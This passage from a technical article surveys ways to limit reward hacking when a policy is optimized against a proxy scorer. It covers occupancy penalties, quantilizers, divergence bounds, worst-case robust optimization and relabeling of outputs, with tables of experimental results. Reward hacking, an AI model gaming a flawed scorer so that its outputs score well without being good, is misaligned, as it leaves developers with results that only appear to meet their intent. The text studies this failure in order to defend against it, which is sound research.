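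They trained policies with both kinds of penalty and estimated the occupancy ratios with a second network, trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. They call this method ORPO, for occupancy-regularized policy optimization. The table gives the median true reward (in thousands for traffic and glucose) over five runs at the best penalty weight.

| Environment | Base policy | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
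|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | same as on actions |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Occupancy penalties did better in all four environments with several steps, and by a wide margin in the glucose simulator. The advantage of χ² over KL was smaller and less consistent. These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best penalty weight using true reward, which a developer normally can't do.

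### Limits on the probability ratio

A simpler guarantee follows from limiting how much more likely any single output can become. Let C be the harm an output does, with C ≥ 0. If no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, then

E[C] = E₀[w · C] ≤ E₀[C] / q.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer because it limits expected harm however harm, value and error depend on one another. A quantilizer keeps the top fraction q of base outputs, so each of them becomes exactly 1/q times as likely. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times the base's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

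If each of the one-in-a-million outputs counts as a harm of 10, the base policy's average harm is 0.00001. Keeping the top 1% raises it to at most 0.001. Keeping the top millionth allows an average harm of 10, which is no protection. That is roughly what happened at a cutoff of 8.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what this implies for value. If the scorer never underrates an output, the error X can itself play the part of the harm, and

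E[V] ≥ E[U] − E₀[X] / q.

For the coins with the cutoff at 1, q is 3/4 and the bound is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3, which equals the average value that the cutoff achieved. For the trained coin policy, the largest ratio is 8/3, so the bound is 0, below the actual average of 1/3.

Taylor proved that when the scorer doesn't underrate, no policy offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable q. Carey shows that the result depends on this condition. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, knowing their average under the base policy is useless, because enormous overrating of some outputs can cancel out enormous underrating of others. Every policy except the base can then do arbitrarily badly. If instead the scorer can overrate only up to some limit but can underrate without limit, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base policy or taking the highest-scoring output.

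Carey also tried quantilizers in three games, training networks to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. In all three, the quantilizers beat a reinforcement learner that exploited the proxy, but they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose proxy rewarded leaning forward. The best version there used q = 0.01, which leaves 38 of the 3,835 demonstrations. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, though Video Pinball was the only game that met the theorem's condition. A network trained on a few demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, so the experiments test the approximation more than the bound.

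A limit on KL divergence gives no comparable protection when harm is heavy-tailed, for the same reason that Kwa and colleagues' first theorem holds. Suppose harm exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1, so that it averages 1.5. A policy that raises the probability of harm above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand doubles the average harm, yet its KL divergence is only 0.013 nats. Its χ² divergence is about 1,000 and its largest probability ratio is a million, so a small limit on either would have ruled it out.

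| Limit on the optimized policy | Largest possible average harm | Requirement on harm at the base |
|---|---|---|
| No output more than 1/q times as likely | E₀[C] / q | Finite mean |
| χ² at most c | E₀[C] + σ√c | Finite variance σ² |
| KL at most K | E₀[C] + σ√(2K) | Sub-Gaussian with variance σ² |

If the ratio is at most 1/q, then χ² is at most 1/q − 1, and if χ² is at most c, then the KL divergence is at most log(1 + c). Stricter limits require less knowledge of the tail.

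The ratio limit restricts good outputs as much as bad ones. If the base policy finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a policy with a limit of 100 finds one at most once in ten thousand. Kwa saw a similar restriction in the χ² limit of Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, and thought that limit would probably be useful only when the base policy is already capable. A ratio limit of 100 is plenty for a base policy that often produces good answers but can't pick them out.

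MIRI adds that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Repeated choices call for caution partly because the probability ratios multiply. An agent that quantilizes ten choices in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the limit on the ratio would have to apply to the whole sequence.

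### Optimizing against the worst compatible reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) look for the best guarantee that the correlation between proxy and true reward can provide. For each policy, they consider every true reward that has a given mean and variance and a correlation of r with the proxy, and find the one under which the policy performs worst. They then train the policy to do as well as possible in that worst case.

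The worst case has an exact formula. This time, split value instead of the score, so that Z_V = r · Z_U + Y, where Y is uncorrelated with the score and has variance 1 − r². Write a for the rise in average score in standard deviations. The part of w that is a straight-line function of the score has variance a² and can't affect the average of Y. Only the rest can, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives

E[Z_V] ≥ r · a − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − a²).

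For tilting in the normal example, this raises the guarantee from 0.19 to 0.23 at β = 2 and from −0.53 to −0.48 at β = 1. Both bounds become positive at the same point, when a² exceeds (1 − r²) · χ². The new bound therefore guarantees larger gains but doesn't certify any policy that Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem didn't already cover.

Weights of the form w = 1 + a · Z_U have no worst-case loss, because χ² then equals a² and the second term vanishes. The gain in V is exactly r · a standard deviations for every scorer with correlation r, whatever the dependence between value and error. For example, weights of 0, 1 and 2 on the three coin scores raise average value from 1/2 to 3/4. Because no weight can be negative, a can't be large. If the lowest score is two standard deviations below average, a can be at most 0.5.

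Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in the same five environments. Its worst-case returns were better, which is unsurprising because the method optimizes them, and its true reward was competitive. In a more informative test, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The new method had the highest average and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlations. Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO improved when they trained its ratio-estimating network more thoroughly, because the policy then spent less time in situations that the base policy never visits. The guarantee does not cover such situations, and the worst-case figures exclude them.

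A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time, with unknown weights. This assumption rules out many implausible rewards and shows which features a policy neglects. The variant did best when the true reward depended on the assumed features, and did worse when it involved features absent from training.

The main practical weakness is the choice of r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. But the guarantee holds only if r is no higher than the real correlation under the base policy, so labelling base outputs would be a safer way to choose it.

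### New labels on the optimized policy's outputs

The other approach is to use data from the current policy instead of relying on the old base distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), compares reward hacking to the feedback loops that arise when analysts repeatedly choose new analyses based on earlier results. A reward model can predict preferences well on the old answers but badly on the answers that training then favours. If experts label outputs from the current policy, the developer can measure the correlation on those outputs or use them to train a new scorer.

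Further optimization moves the distribution again, so the new measurement soon goes out of date too. Repeating the measurement often can still make the guarantees much stronger. In the normal example, tilting with β = 1 raises average V by 1. A developer can reach the same final policy in several equal steps, measuring the correlation again before each one and adding up the guaranteed gains.

| Number of steps | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu, Sun and Zheng |
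|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.53 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The policy and its actual gain are the same in every row, and only the developer's knowledge differs. With small steps, each set of weights is close to a straight line in the score, which is the case where the correlation settles the outcome. (The labels used to measure the correlation should not be the ones used to train the scorer, since a scorer looks better than it is on its own training data.)

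Small steps also give the developer time to notice rare failures. Suppose the one-in-a-million outputs are present and each step raises 1/β by 0.1. After ten steps they make up 0.8% of the policy's outputs, so a thousand labeled outputs would include about eight of them. A single jump to β = 0.6 would raise their share to about half.

New labels can also be used to retrain the scorer. As described earlier, Gao and colleagues estimate that k rounds of retraining add β · d · log k to the final gold reward. Taken literally, this is too optimistic. It implies that ten rounds would raise the peak gold reward tenfold, and that dividing a fixed distance into more rounds would increase the gain without limit. The unlimited gain arises because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at the start, where Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds. The curve's constants may also change from round to round,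 since each new scorer has to distinguish between answers that are already better than the last batch.

Once optimization stops, a developer can label a fresh random sample of the final policy's outputs. A thousand labels give the policy's average value to within about 0.06 standard deviations, with no assumption about the scorer's errors. But they can easily miss a failure that occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of outputs, and they measure only what the labellers can judge. Labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to match their intent, a source of over-optimization that Gao and colleagues point out but do not include in their experiments.
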